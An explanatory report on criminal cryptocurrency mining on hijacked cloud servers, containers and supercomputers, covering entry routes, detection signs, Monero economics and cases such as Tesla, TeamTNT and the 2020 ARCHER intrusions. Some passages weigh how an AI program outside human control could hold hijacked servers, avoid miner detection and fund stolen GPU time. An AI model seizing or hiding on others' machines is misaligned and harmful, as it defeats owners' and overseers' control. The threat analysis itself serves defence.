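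A cloud customer controls rented machines through a web page, called a management console, or through an interface for other programs. Either can be used to start programs on those machines, so both need at least a password. PortSwigger's *Hackers infiltrated electric car giant’s cloud environment* reports that RedLock, a cloud security company, found hundreds of Kubernetes consoles open to the internet without a password. Kubernetes is a program that manages groups of cloud machines.

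Container services can be open in the same way. A container is a package that holds a program and everything it needs to run. Many cloud machines use Docker, software that fetches and starts containers on request. If Docker accepts requests from strangers, an intruder can make it start a container with a miner inside, without guessing a password or exploiting a flaw. Red Hat describes two campaigns that put malicious containers on thousands of Docker machines and dozens of Kubernetes clusters. Some databases can also run commands on their host machine, so an intruder can use an exposed database with a weak password to start a miner.

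Other intruders log in with an access key that they found in somebody's code. An access key is a long password that one program uses to log in to another. Programmers sometimes write the key directly into a program, so anyone can read it if they publish the code. Google's investigators commonly find keys written into code at client companies, according to Google Cloud's *H2 2024 Threat Horizons Report* (2024). Deleting the key from the current version doesn't help much, because code archives keep the old versions. People may put off replacing the key because they would have to change and re-release the program.

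Many cloud machines, such as test servers, stay online after the project they served has ended, according to Fuentes, Hilt and colleagues in *A Floating Battleground*, a study of cloud mining by the security company Trend Micro. The department that started them no longer monitors them, and Fuentes and colleagues suggest this may be one reason why so much outdated software turns up in the cloud. These machines are the rented equivalent of the comatose servers that Koomey and Taylor found in company data centres.

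The table shows how intruders got into Google customers' cloud systems, for mining or any other purpose. It combines figures from Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons H2 2025 Report* (2025) and *Cloud Threat Horizons Report H1 2026* (2026).

| Way in | First half of 2025 | Second half of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Weak or missing passwords and keys | 47.1% | 27.2% |
| Wrong settings | 29.4% | 21.0% |
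| Exposed control page or interface | 11.8% | 4.9% |
| Software flaws | 2.9% | 44.5% |

Google suggests that its safer default settings have closed the easy routes and pushed intruders towards software flaws. That may be part of the reason, but the samples look small. The percentages are consistent with 34 cases in the first half of 2025 and 81 in the second, which would mean that cases involving software flaws rose from one to 36. One or two widely exploited flaws could account for much of that rise. In the second half, intruders installed miners using React2Shell, the December flaw in website software, and another flaw in a program called XWiki.

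### Tesla's open console

The best-known case of cloud mining, at Tesla, came to light in February 2018. RedLock's researchers had already found miners in the cloud systems of Aviva, a British insurer, and Gemalto, which makes SIM cards. That work eventually led them to Tesla, according to PC Gamer's *Hackers infiltrated Tesla's Amazon cloud account to mine cryptocurrency*.

Tesla had a Kubernetes console on the internet with no password. Intruders could use it to reach the company's pods, the small groups of containers that Kubernetes runs together. One pod contained access keys to Tesla's Amazon cloud account, where the company stored telemetry and other sensitive data. The intruders ran mining software inside one of the pods.

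A miner normally gets paid by joining a mining pool, a group whose members combine their guesses and share the reward. The mining software connects to the pool's server, receives work and sends back results. The pool credits a wallet, an account on the currency's network that anyone can open without giving a name. The intruders at Tesla ran a private pool instead of using a well-known public one, so a check against a list of known pools would have missed it. TechTarget reports that the console showed fairly low processor use, which RedLock took as a sign that the intruders were deliberately keeping it low.

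Nobody has published how long the miners ran or how much they earned, according to Trend Micro's *Tesla and Jenkins Servers Fall Victim to Cryptominers*. RedLock told Tesla, which quickly closed the opening. Tesla said its initial investigation had found no indication of harm to customer privacy or vehicle safety (Barker, 2018, *Hackers exploit Tesla's AWS servers to mine cryptocurrency*). RedLock's researchers thought an automatic check of Tesla's settings could have found the open console immediately, according to Computer Weekly.

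RedLock reported that the intruders mined cryptocurrency on a system Tesla was already running. They may also have been able to start new machines with the Amazon keys, depending on the permissions Tesla had given those keys.

### Starting new machines on a stolen account

An intruder who takes over existing machines can install only as many miners as those machines can hold, as BetaNews' *Cryptojacking* points out. With a stolen cloud login, the intruder can order new machines until the account's quota runs out or someone raises the alarm.

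AWS's *GuardDuty Extended Threat Detection uncovers cryptomining campaign on Amazon EC2* describes a campaign against Amazon's customers that began in November 2025. The intruders first looked up each account's quota and tested what the stolen login allowed them to do. They then created 14 groups of machines that could grow automatically. Each group was set to start with 20 machines and could expand to 999, which would have allowed nearly 14,000 machines in total. Few accounts can have had a quota anywhere near that. The intruders evidently wanted whatever the quota allowed, because once the groups could grow no further, they started more machines directly to use up the rest.

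They ordered ordinary machines and ones with GPUs, including types that customers rent for AI work. They also set up container clusters, sometimes more than 50 in one attack. In the example AWS published, the intruders requested ten copies of the miner with 16 processor cores each, so fifty clusters like that would use 8,000 cores. The container package with the miner had more than 100,000 downloads before its host removed it, but one account could download it many times, so this is not a count of victims.

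Microsoft has seen the same pattern on its own cloud. In one attack, the intruder created machines in one region of the world after another and finished in three hours. Asking for a higher quota is risky because the provider reviews such requests, but some intruders did it anyway, up to a month before they used the extra capacity. In nearly all the cases Microsoft investigated, the stolen account had no second login step, such as a code sent to a phone. Microsoft found no sign of password guessing and thinks most of the logins had probably leaked somewhere else.

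Google tracks a group it calls TRIPLESTRENGTH, which got at least some of its logins from malware that steals saved passwords. At first the group created mining machines in the hijacked accounts. Later it used accounts with broad permissions to add its own accounts as billing contacts on the victim's project, then started large machines at the victim's expense. Google Cloud's *H1 2025 Threat Horizons Report* (2025) says Google responded by tightening its logging of billing changes and gradually requiring a second login step. The group also advertised access to servers at six cloud companies.

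### What share of hijacked cloud machines mine

In November 2021 Google reported that intruders had used 43 of 50 recently hijacked machines on its cloud (86%) for mining, according to The Block's *Hacked cloud accounts are being used to mine crypto, says Google* (2021). News reports have often repeated the percentage without the sample size. It isn't clear how Google picked the 50 machines, and even if it had picked them at random, the true share could have been anywhere from about 74% to 93%.

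Google's analysts concluded that the intruders had scanned the whole range of Google's cloud addresses rather than choosing particular victims. The fastest break-in came less than 30 minutes after the machine first started, according to ITPro's *Compromised Google Cloud Platform instances are riddled with cryptominers*. Rosenblatt, an editor at Google Cloud, notes that intruders sometimes downloaded the mining software within 22 seconds of getting in. No human administrator can react that fast, so only an automatic block would have prevented the mining.

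In the first half of 2024, the latest period with a comparable figure, 58.8% of intrusions led to mining, down from 65% in the previous half-year. Google Cloud doesn't give the number of cases, but all four percentages in its chart are multiples of 1/17, so there may have been only 17 cases, ten of them mining. If those cases were a random sample, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 36% to 78%. Mining's share may have fallen since 2021, but these numbers are too small to establish that.

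Later reports don't settle the question. Google's chart for the second half of 2024 has no category for mining. For the second half of 2025, Google reported that intruders were after data in 73% of the incidents its Mandiant investigators or monitoring staff worked on. But a company is more likely to call in investigators over stolen customer records than over a miner on a test server.

### TeamTNT, Kinsing and the fight over servers

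Fuentes and colleagues followed five mining groups, mostly through 2021. TeamTNT was the most vocal. It argued with researchers on Twitter about which attacks were its own, praised analyses it liked, and left notes on hijacked machines offering to fix the faults it had used to get in. One of its scripts contained a message in German saying that the group was really trying to do good. It also stole keys to its victims' Amazon accounts, possibly as a step towards creating machines of its own. In November 2021 it announced that it had quit.

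TeamTNT was small. Fuentes and colleagues counted between 18 and 64 distinct contacts a month from infected machines to its servers, compared with more than 2,000 a month for Kinsing and another group, 8220. The counts cover only what Trend Micro could observe. Open Source Watch cites an estimate by the security company Sysdig that TeamTNT's mining still cost its victims more than $430,000.

Kinsing kept quiet and could exploit more software flaws than any of the other four groups. It also worked fast. When a serious flaw in Log4j, a component of many programs, became public in December 2021, Kinsing was using it within two days. Its software was still spreading in spring 2024, when Google saw intruders install it through exposed PostgreSQL databases with weak passwords. That is a long time for a criminal operation to last, although the people behind it may have changed.

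These groups often exploited the same flaws, so they repeatedly infected the same machines. Each group's software therefore includes a script that looks for known rival programs and shuts them down. Fuentes and colleagues compare these scripts to primitive antivirus programs. They need similar updates, since a rival program that changes its name or location escapes until somebody adds the new name or location to the script.

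Kinsing and 8220 threw each other off the same servers, sometimes several times a day, until Kinsing improved its defences. On one server that Fuentes and colleagues watched, 8220 broke in seven times within a few days and never lasted more than 13 minutes. TeamTNT may have started by looking for machines that Kinsing had already infected.

The group called Outlaw mostly guessed passwords for remote login, while Kinsing and 8220 exploited software flaws, so Outlaw seldom landed on the same machines as the other two and rarely needed its script. The Hajime and Mozi botnets seldom infected the same machines for a similar reason.

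An AI program on a hijacked server would have to share it with cryptocurrency miners. Their scripts mainly look for other miners, so they would probably leave the AI program alone at first. But a miner that uses the whole processor would leave the AI program very little processing power, unless the program could remove the miner and keep others out. Kinsing's record suggests that a program can keep control of a server against persistent rivals, at least for days.

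### The React2Shell wave

The React2Shell flaw gave the mining groups a large new supply of servers in December 2025. Meta disclosed it on Wednesday, December 3. A working attack program was public by the following afternoon, according to Rapid7's *React2Shell (CVE-2025-55182)* (2025), and on Friday morning CISA added React2Shell to its list of flaws that attackers were already using.

Google saw intruders install XMRig, the most common Monero miner, about 48 hours after the disclosure. Decoys run by the Russian security company Kaspersky recorded their first attempts on Friday and many more by Monday. Most attackers first ran a small test to check that the machine was real, which suggests they had encountered decoys before.

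On December 15 Microsoft reported that most of the successful break-ins it had seen were the work of security testers, whom companies hire to attack their own systems. Early counts of attacks on a well-known flaw may therefore include many authorized tests. Most of the programs that real attackers installed after breaking in were miners.

Miners were also the main malware in attacks on Russian insurance, online retail and IT companies, according to *Adversaries exploit CVE‑2025‑55182 to attack Russian companies* by the Russian security company BI.ZONE. In attacks outside Russia, BI.ZONE saw a wider mix of malware, including remote-control tools.

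One victim was CovenLabs, a small software firm whose development server, rented from Amazon, ended up mining cryptocurrency. The firm published an account of the attack, *React2Shell (CVE-2025-55182) Exploitation on AWS EC2*. Development servers are easy to overlook in an emergency because the people patching think first of the website customers use.

How many servers ended up mining is unknown, because counts of unpatched addresses don't show which ones anyone broke into.

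### What gives a miner away

There are few good measurements of how long miners go unnoticed, and the published cases lean towards quick discovery. BI.ZONE's *React2Shell* (2026) reports that the firm's monitoring team took 13 minutes on average to respond to three of the React2Shell attacks on Russian companies, and stopped all three. But these companies were paying for a team to watch their machines. A miner on a forgotten server may run until someone cancels the server for another reason, and that case would never appear in a security company's report.

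The most obvious sign of a miner is high processor load. Fuentes and colleagues ran XMRig on one of their own cloud machines, which was also hosting a web service. Processor use rose from 13% to 100%, and the web service became very slow or unusable. If the machine served customers, they would soon complain to its owner. Intruders can avoid this by limiting the miner's processor use, as Tesla's intruders apparently did, but then they earn less. On a machine that is already 13% busy, a miner that keeps the total at 50% gets 37% of the processor instead of 87%, and earns less than half as much.

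The bill is a slower signal. In the same experiment, the machine's cost rose from about $20 to $130 a month. A large company may never question an extra $110 for one small machine. Charges for hundreds of new machines on a stolen account are hard to miss, but a customer who looks only at the monthly invoice may find out weeks too late. Cloud companies offer alerts for unusual spending, which help if the customer has switched them on.

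Miners can also be detected by where they send their results. Microsoft treats a connection from a cloud machine to any known mining pool as a strong sign of a break-in, since few companies have a legitimate reason to contact one. Miners can avoid this check by using a private pool. An AI program would also avoid it because it doesn't need a pool, but it would still increase the machine's load and the owner's bill.

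When an intruder creates new machines, the orders look unusual. Microsoft lists several signs: users creating machines for the first time, GPUs in a company that had never rented any, machines in regions where the company does no business, and a burst of failed orders as the quota runs out. An alarm shortens the theft only if a person or an automatic rule acts on it. In the November 2025 campaign, AWS's automatic monitoring detected that stolen logins were being used from unfamiliar places and for unfamiliar actions, but the miners were still running within ten minutes.

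Fewer cloud machines than office computers have security software, although they should be easier to watch because most of them do the same job all day and anything new stands out. Fuentes and colleagues found that mining groups therefore seldom had to change their tools, and Outlaw's methods hardly changed between its 2019 and 2020 campaigns.

Many companies also treat a miner as a nuisance and delete it without investigating further, though it may be their only warning of a worse attack. Some criminals break into servers to sell the access, and they run a miner to earn a little while they wait for a buyer, who will typically want to steal data or lock the owner's files for ransom.

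## What mining on stolen machines earns, and why Monero

A hijacked server mining cryptocurrency earns the intruder roughly 26 cents a day at late-2026 prices. Mining is profitable only because intruders can take over thousands of servers and the owners pay the running costs.

### How miners get paid

A cryptocurrency records payments in blocks, and miners compete to add the next block. A miner runs the block's contents and a trial number through a hash function, a calculation whose result looks random, and checks whether the result begins with enough zeros. If it doesn't, the miner tries another number. Each extra binary zero required doubles the average number of guesses, according to Trail of Bits' *State of the Art Proof-of-Work* (2019).

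The first miner to complete a block receives newly issued coins. The network adjusts the difficulty of mining so that blocks arrive at about the same rate however many machines are mining. The number of new coins per day is almost fixed, so each machine's share shrinks as more machines join.

A server mining alone at 10,000 guesses a second would find a Monero block about once every 2.7 years at the network's October 2026 size. Joining a pool gives a steadier income. Each member works on an easier version of the puzzle, and the solutions it sends back determine its share of the coins. *Malicious cryptocurrency miners* (Konoth, van Wegberg and colleagues, 2019) explains that slower machines get easier puzzles, so even a phone can contribute.

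A miner's income per day is:

R = (h / H) × E × P × (1 − f)

Here h is the miner's hash rate (its guesses per second) and H is the hash rate of the whole network, including that miner. E is the number of coins issued per day, P is the price of a coin and f is the pool's fee. Monero pools charged up to about 1% in June 2026, according to MiningBoard's *Monero (XMR) mining*. An honest miner would also subtract the cost of electricity and equipment.

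### Why hijackers gave up Bitcoin

Criminals began mining Bitcoin on other people's PCs as early as 2009, the year it started. But a Bitcoin guess always takes the same few steps and needs little memory, so engineers could design chips that do nothing else. As these chips joined the network, H rose enormously while E did not, and an ordinary PC's share of the coins fell to almost nothing.

In November 2025, Bitcoin mining paid an average of $39.82 a day for every million billion guesses per second, according to Hashrate Index's *Luxor Hashrate Lookback Series* (2025). At that rate, ten thousand hijacked servers would earn about 40 cents a day in total, even if each made a billion guesses per second, which is a generous assumption for an ordinary processor.

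Security companies concluded in 2014 that malicious mining wasn't profitable on PCs, and Konoth and colleagues write that Bitcoin-mining botnets declined. In *A First Look at the Crypto-Mining Malware Ecosystem*, Pastrana and Suarez-Tangil (2019) found about 62,000 malware samples containing a Monero wallet and only 7,600 containing a Bitcoin one. The Bitcoin pools they checked had paid the Bitcoin wallets less than $5,000 in total.

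### CryptoNight and RandomX

Monero started in 2014 with a mining algorithm called CryptoNight, which needs memory as well as calculation. This greatly reduced the advantage of specialized chips and made mining on home computers worthwhile again. Monero's developers changed the algorithm from time to time, including in April 2018, October 2018 and March 2019, to discourage anyone from designing a chip for it.

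At the end of 2019 they replaced it with RandomX. For each guess, a miner has to generate and run a series of short random programs. The programs use many of the operations that ordinary processors are good at, such as arithmetic with decimal fractions, and they keep reading from a block of about two gigabytes of data. A chip that could do all this quickly would need most of the parts of an ordinary processor, so it would have much less of an advantage over one. GPUs also do comparatively badly, according to RandomX's documentation.

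Monero's hash rate rose from 309 million to 952 million guesses per second in the week after it switched from CryptoNight to RandomX, according to FXStreet's *Monero (XMR) hash rate jumped by nearly 200% in seven days* (2019). A RandomX guess takes a different amount of work from a CryptoNight guess, so the rise does not mean that three times as many machines were mining.

RandomX has not kept out specialized hardware completely. WhatToMine's *Monero (XMR)* lists a Bitmain machine, released in September 2023, that makes 212,000 guesses per second, about as many as 21 ordinary servers. By comparison, a modern Bitcoin machine can outperform a server by a factor of more than 100,000.

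Monero also hides who paid whom and how much. In *The Real Cost of Cryptomining*, an analysis by the security company Sysdig, Lang (2022) says the coins are hard to follow once they leave the pool. Lang adds that Monero was the most valuable private currency that could be mined without a GPU.

Joining a pool is also easy, because many ask only for a wallet address. After talking to two pool administrators, Konoth and colleagues concluded that pool operators may not care whether a member is using a botnet, because the extra mining raises the pool's profit. One administrator eventually blocked payments to a wallet the researchers had reported, but the hijacked machines kept mining and the pool kept the coins.

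Thieves may find it harder to turn Monero into ordinary money as exchanges stop trading it. On November 26, 2026, KuCoin, the exchange with the most Monero trading, announced that it would stop trading the coin four days later. Belov (2026), in *Monero’s Delisting Nightmare Continues*, reports that another exchange, MEXC, had stopped nine days earlier, and that Binance had announced the same step in 2024. Monero's price fell from $525 to $447 in less than five hours, which cut the dollar income from mining it on hijacked servers by 15%.

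### What 10,000 servers would earn

Monero issues 0.6 coins every two minutes, or 432 a day. At $447 each, they are worth about $193,000. Apart from small transaction fees, that is all the world's Monero miners can earn in a day. The network's hash rate was 7.17 billion guesses per second on October 26, according to EconoTimes' *Monero Hashrate Reaches 7.17 GH/s, 4.9% Below January Peak* (2026).

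A reasonable round estimate for each hijacked server is 10,000 guesses per second. CryptUnit's *rX Mining Algo Overview & Stats* lists 8,000 to 11,900 for a range of older server processors. Ten thousand servers would then add 100 million guesses per second, or 1.38% of the network's new total. They would mine 5.9 coins a day, worth about $2,630 after a 1% fee.

The table shows how the result changes with the price and the number of servers. The June row uses a price of $347 and a network speed of 6.43 billion guesses per second, both from the mining company Kryptex (2026).

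| Servers | Price and network | Income per day | Per server |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | June 2026 | $2,260 | 23 cents |
| 10,000 | Before the fall on November 26 | $3,090 | 31 cents |
| 10,000 | After the fall | $2,630 | 26 cents |
| 100,000 | After the fall | $23,400 | 23 cents |
| 1,000,000 | After the fall | $111,000 | 11 cents |

A hundred times as many servers would bring in only about 42 times as much money, since they would mostly be competing with each other. The last row is unrealistic because a million servers would have 58% of the network's hash rate, and a miner with more than half can spend the same coins twice. If people noticed, the price would probably collapse.

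These figures assume the miner uses the whole processor all day. The processors on CryptUnit's list have at least 16 cores, but many cloud customers rent only two or four. A miner on one of those small machines would earn a few cents a day.

### Who earned the money

Pastrana and Suarez-Tangil did the largest study of criminal mining income from the period before RandomX. They collected 4.5 million malware samples from 2007 to early 2019 and identified 1.2 million as mining malware. About 213,000 of these were supporting programs, such as ones that download the miner, and the rest were miners.

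Monero hides payments between wallets, but many mining pools publish how much they have paid each member. Pastrana and Suarez-Tangil ran mining malware in isolated test systems, or used records of earlier runs, to find which wallets it mined for. They then looked up how much the pools had paid those wallets. They grouped samples that shared a wallet, a download server or other equipment into campaigns, each probably the work of one person or group.

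The pools had paid 2,235 Monero campaigns a total of about 741,000 coins, or 4.37% of all the Monero then in circulation. The true share was probably higher, because MinerGate, a pool that appeared in thousands of malware samples, doesn't publish its payments, and the total leaves out mining in web browsers. But the total also includes every coin paid to a wallet found in malware, even if the wallet's owner mined some of them honestly.

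They valued the 741,000 coins at about $58 million, mostly using the price on the day of each payment. Nobody knows when the criminals sold. One campaign, which started in 2014, mined about 28,000 coins that were worth only $95,000 when the pools paid them out. At $447 each, those coins would be worth $12.5 million, and all 741,000 would be worth about $331 million.

The top ten of the 2,235 campaigns mined 60% of the coins. The largest, which the researchers named Freebuf, mined 163,756 coins worth about $20 million, over a third of the dollar total for all campaigns. But 2,013 campaigns, or 90%, received fewer than 100 coins each. (The paper's text gives 99%, but its table supports 90%.) A hundred coins would have brought in $5,400 at $54 each, the average price the researchers used when they had no payment dates.

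Starting early helped campaigns earn more. Of the 15 that mined more than 10,000 coins, seven began in 2014, when far fewer machines were competing. But later campaigns could still do well, as Freebuf did after starting in June 2016.

In September 2018 the researchers reported Freebuf's wallets to the largest pools, and two of the wallets were banned in October. One pool operator revealed that machines at 5,352 IP addresses had been mining for one of these wallets and machines at 8,099 for the other. The wallets had received only 0.07 and 0.16 coins per address, respectively. Freebuf's operator switched to another pool, but Freebuf's income fell considerably after the ban and an algorithm change, also in October.

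Changes to Monero's algorithm may have done more damage than bans. After each change, a hijacked machine earned nothing until someone updated its mining software. About 72% of campaigns had stopped by the April 2018 change, 89% by October and nearly 97% by March 2019. The changes can't explain all of this, since 63% of campaigns lasted less than a year and the price of Monero fell steeply during 2018. The March 2019 figure is also premature, because the data end a month after that change and some operators may have been slow to update.

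If 4.37% of Monero mining were still criminal, criminals would be using the equivalent of about 31,000 fully used servers and earning around $3.1 million a year. The share may have changed a lot since 2019, but even a share five times as large would be equivalent to about 155,000 servers, well under a million.

### Cameras, phones and web browsers

Criminals also tried mining on much weaker machines. In 2014 a worm called Darlloz mined two minor currencies, Dogecoin and Mincoin, on devices such as internet-connected cameras. Konoth and colleagues cite an estimate by the security company Symantec that the worm earned about $196.

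In 2017 another program, Shell.Miner, took over Raspberry Pis, which are small, cheap computers popular with hobbyists, by logging in with their factory passwords. It mined 45 Monero coins in three months, worth $6,300 at the time. The botnet made 2,400 guesses per second and a Raspberry Pi managed eight to ten, so it must have had 240 to 300 machines (the paper gives 3,000, apparently by mistake). Each machine therefore earned at least $21 in three months, which was good money for such a small computer.

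Phones were far slower than PCs at mining. Three phones tested by Konoth and colleagues made 8, 15 and 20 CryptoNight guesses per second, compared with 9 for a Raspberry Pi 3 and 170 to 320 for desktop PCs. Two families of mining malware nevertheless got into Google's app store disguised as wallpaper. Mining drains a phone's battery quickly, so a later version of one family ran only while the phone was charging.

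Konoth and colleagues concluded that small devices had become attractive targets, but RandomX changed this within a year. It needs 2,080 megabytes of memory to run at full speed, about twice what a Raspberry Pi 3 has. A slower mode needs only 256 megabytes. In an early test, a Raspberry Pi 3 made two guesses per second, and the developers expected better software to raise this to about 20. According to the RandomX documentation, the memory requirement rules out many of the cheap devices that make up large botnets.

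If each of the 1.8 million TV boxes in the Kimwolf botnet made 20 guesses per second, mining Monero would earn the whole botnet only about $950 a day, or $28,600 a month. At ByteConnect's advertised rate, passing on other people's traffic through every box would earn $126,000 a month. This difference helps explain why Kimwolf's operators installed proxy software instead of miners.

Mining in a web browser didn't require breaking into the visitor's computer. From 2017, a service called Coinhive offered a small Monero miner that website owners could add to their pages. It ran on each visitor's processor for as long as the page was open, and Coinhive kept 30% of the coins. Some owners asked visitors for permission, but many didn't, and criminals also added the miner to websites they had hacked.

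Browser mining earned little. Konoth and colleagues calculated that 10,000 visitors who each stayed for five minutes would earn a website about $1.30, while one pop-up ad shown to the same people would earn 2.7 times as much. Mining made sense only for sites where people stay a long time, such as film streaming sites.

Coinhive closed in March 2019, after Monero lost more than 80% of its value in a year and just before another change of algorithm. RandomX then removed most of the remaining business. It uses two gigabytes of memory, which a web page can't easily claim, and a type of rounding that browsers lack. Browser miners for RandomX exist but are slow. Even if each visitor's PC managed 250 guesses per second, the same 10,000 visits would now earn about 23 cents.

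### What the victims pay

Based on its study of the mining group TeamTNT, Sysdig estimates that the victims of cloud mining pay about $53 for every dollar the miner earns. Lang reports that Sysdig found ten of the group's wallets, which had received about 40 coins worth $8,100 in April 2022. Sysdig's *2022 Cloud-Native Threat Report* (2022) puts the cost to victims at more than $430,000.

Sysdig estimated the second number from its own tests, not from actual bills. Its researchers mined on several types of machine in Amazon's cloud and found that one coin cost a median of about $11,000 in rental charges, which comes to $440,000 for 40 coins. The ratio is the rental cost of mining a coin divided by the coin's price, so it barely depends on how many coins TeamTNT mined. Undiscovered wallets would raise both the earnings and the cost.

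The ratio of what the owner pays to what the miner earns changes with the price of Monero, the size of the network and the price of renting a server. In the worked example with 10,000 servers, each server earns 1.1 cents an hour. At a ratio of 53, the owner would pay about 58 cents an hour for each one. Amazon's standard price for a machine of that power has typically been more than a dollar an hour, which would put the ratio nearer 100.

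The $430,000 probably overstates what TeamTNT's known mining added to its victims' bills, because it assumes that they rented the machines only for the miner. That is true when a thief starts new machines on a stolen account, but TeamTNT mostly broke into servers that were already running, and many of the owners would have paid the same rent anyway. The mining may have slowed their websites, or raised their bills if the cloud company automatically added machines to handle the load.

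For a company that owns its servers, the extra cost is mainly electricity. If mining makes a server draw another 200 watts, it uses an extra 4.8 kilowatt-hours a day, which cost 48 cents at ten cents each. The thief earns 26 cents a day. Even in this case, where the victim's costs are low, the victim loses nearly twice what the thief gains. Someone paying for the electricity would lose money by mining on the same server.

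TeamTNT allegedly took over more than 10,000 machines in one campaign. If so, its known wallets received less than a dollar per machine, and most of those machines can't have mined at full power for long.

### What a GPU earns by mining, and what it rents for

GPUs used to be much better for mining than ordinary processors, mainly because of Ethereum, the second-largest cryptocurrency. Ethereum stopped using mining in September 2022, and GPU owners had to move to smaller currencies that pay much less.

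In mid-2026, mining with Ethereum's old algorithm paid $0.0028 a day per million guesses per second, according to MiningBoard's *Monero Block Reward Schedule*. At Microsoft's figure of 175 million guesses per second, an A100 would earn 49 cents a day, or about two cents an hour, only about twice what an ordinary server processor earns from Monero. The smaller T4 would earn seven cents a day.

Renting an A100 has typically cost between one and four dollars an hour in recent years. At two dollars, the rent is about 100 times the two cents an hour that the card earns by mining. Some other currencies may pay better for a while, but even ten times the income would be only 20 cents an hour. These currencies also have small networks, so a thief with a large cluster would soon control most of the mining power, and each machine he added would mainly take income from his others.

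The investment firm VanEck (2026) reports that the largest American Bitcoin mining companies are giving up some of their mining and leasing their electricity supply to AI companies for 10 to 15 years. Their Bitcoin chips can't be used for AI, but their power connections are valuable to AI companies.

A thief with stolen GPUs therefore has a strong reason not to mine with them. The obvious alternatives are to rent them out secretly or to run AI models on them and sell the answers. The thief could not charge the full market price, because the seller would be anonymous and the machines might disappear at any moment. But even at a 90% discount, an A100 would bring in 20 cents an hour, ten times its income from mining. Thieves also steal access to AI models that other people are running, and Sysdig (2024) describes one such theft that cost the victim $30,000 in three hours.

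Mining still has the advantage of needing no customers. A mining pool accepts work from anyone at any hour, so a thief can start earning within minutes and loses little if the owner shuts the machine down the next day. Someone who hijacks a few GPUs for a weekend may reasonably choose to mine for two cents an hour rather than look for someone to buy the computing time.

An AI program outside human control could run on a stolen GPU and would not need to sell anything. Ordinary servers would be more useful to it as a source of money, but they earn little. Renting one A100 at two dollars an hour costs $48 a day, and earning that much would take about 180 hijacked servers, all mining Monero at full power.

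## Hijacked supercomputers and AI clusters

A supercomputer is thousands of ordinary computers joined by a fast network, and an AI cluster is much the same with GPUs. A single login can therefore give an intruder as much computing power as breaking into hundreds or thousands of separate computers. Some of the earliest people caught mining cryptocurrency on such machines already had logins.

### Insiders

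In February 2014 someone at Harvard set up Dogecoin mining on Odyssey, a research cluster with 14,000 processor cores, according to insideHPC's *Harvard Supercomputer Highjacked to Mine Cryptocurrency* (2014). The miner was in a contest and used enough of the cluster to be a nuisance. The Harvard Crimson's *Harvard Research Computing Resources Misused for ‘Dogecoin’ Mining Operation* reports that the university permanently banned the person from its research computers. A researcher who invested in Dogecoin guessed that several days of mining there could have earned hundreds or perhaps thousands of dollars.

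The next month, the US National Science Foundation (NSF) inspector general's *OIG Semiannual Report March 2014* (2014) described a more expensive case. A researcher had used more than $150,000 worth of supercomputer time at two universities to mine bitcoins worth between $8,000 and $10,000. He claimed to be testing the machines, but neither university had authorised any tests. NSF suspended him from funding across the government.

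In February 2018 Russia arrested engineers at its nuclear research centre in Sarov for using a supercomputer to mine bitcoin, according to Nextgov's *Russian Nuclear Scientists Were Arrested for Using a Supercomputer to Mine Bitcoin* (2018). The Moscow Times' *Russia Busts Crypto Miners at Secret Nuclear Weapons Lab* notes that the centre keeps its supercomputers on a network isolated from the internet. An internet-wide scan would not find these machines, but isolation does little to protect them from people who work in the building.

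Three employees were convicted. They had mined bitcoin from May to September 2017, mostly at night and on idle computers. The damage came to $17,700, according to court papers cited in The Moscow Times' *Russian Nuclear Scientist Jailed for Mining Bitcoins at Secret Lab* (2019). One man received three years and three months in a penal colony, another a four-year suspended sentence, and the third a $7,000 fine.

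### The May 2020 intrusions

On May 11, 2020, the University of Edinburgh took Britain's national supercomputer, ARCHER, offline because someone had broken into the machines its users log in through. The university had to replace every password and SSH key, according to Infosecurity Magazine. An SSH key is a file that lets its owner log in to a remote machine without typing that machine's password.

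Several other European centres closed their machines in the same period. The Leibniz computing centre in Bavaria disconnected a cluster, the Jülich research centre shut down three systems and the Technical University in Dresden shut down one, according to TechRadar's *Hackers turn supercomputers into cryptocurrency mining rigs*. Switzerland's national centre cut off outside access to its supercomputers, according to ZDNet's *Supercomputers hacked across Europe to mine cryptocurrency*.

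James Davenport, a mathematician who led the University of Bath's response, published a timeline in *An Attack on the Nation's Supercomputers* (2026). Bath's staff forwarded the first warning late on Monday night, in an email with a vague subject line. On Wednesday afternoon they concluded that intruders had got into Balena, the university's 3,000-core cluster, and took it offline for nine days. Bath later treated May 3 as the start of the attack, ten days before anyone there was sure of it.

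Warnings spread slowly between centres. Jülich told the German office of Cray, which had made Edinburgh's supercomputer. That office told Cray's British office, which told Edinburgh. At Bath, the spam filter caught the response team's emails.

### What the investigators established

The most specific public findings came from the security team of EGI, an organisation that coordinates research computing across Europe. The team published samples of the malware and described two incidents that it thought might be related. It said that in both, a group was breaking into academic data centres to mine cryptocurrency on their processors, "hopping from one victim to another using compromised SSH credentials". The currency was apparently Monero, according to The Block's *Academic super-computers targeted by malicious crypto miners* (2020).

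The security company Cado examined the samples and thought one group was behind the attacks. It traced the stolen logins to universities in Canada, China and Poland, according to Silicon UK's *Supercomputers Across Europe Shut Down After Crypto-Mining Attacks*.

Many news reports then treated mining as the motive for the attacks behind all the shutdowns, though EGI had not established this. Edinburgh said reports linking ARCHER to mining were incorrect, and The Block amended its article. On May 20 EGI (2020) wrote only that mining malware had affected the targeted computers "in some instances". It had no evidence that its own members' data centres were affected.

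Davenport and others doubted that mining was the real motive and thought it might be camouflage, though it isn't clear for what. Edinburgh found no sign that the intruders had affected research or personal data, and Bath did not allow sensitive data on its cluster. Mining is at least a plausible motive for hijacking a machine of ARCHER's size, whose 120,000 cores could earn up to about $2,000 a day in Monero at late-2026 rates.

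It is also unclear how the intruders got full control of the machines. Cado named a flaw from 2019, but Davenport thinks the intruders probably used one that was not yet publicly known. He writes that six years later, people without access to classified information still don't know what that flaw was.

### Why shared research machines are open

A research cluster has to give many people access. Balena had 400 users, half of them students. Researchers usually start on their own university's cluster and move up to regional and national ones, and heavy users keep accounts on as many machines as they can. So a login stolen from a student at a small university may also work on a national supercomputer.

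SSH keys make these moves easier for the thief as well as the student. The user keeps the private half of a key and copies the public half to every machine they want to log in to. They are supposed to protect the private half with a passphrase but can leave it blank, and an administrator who has only the public half can't check whether they did. Users' accounts also typically contain a list of the other systems they have logged in to. Davenport calls this list and a related settings file "the answer to a villain's prayer".

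The machines are also hard to update. Jobs on Balena could run for a week, so waiting for them all to finish before maintenance could take a week or more. Bath updated the cluster about once a year. The company that had assembled it had gone out of business.

High processor use, the usual sign of a miner, is less helpful on research clusters because they are supposed to be busy, and a job that uses every core it has been given looks like ordinary research. But a busy cluster also has less spare capacity, so a miner makes other users wait longer in the queue, and researchers with deadlines complain. The Sarov engineers avoided this problem by mining at night.

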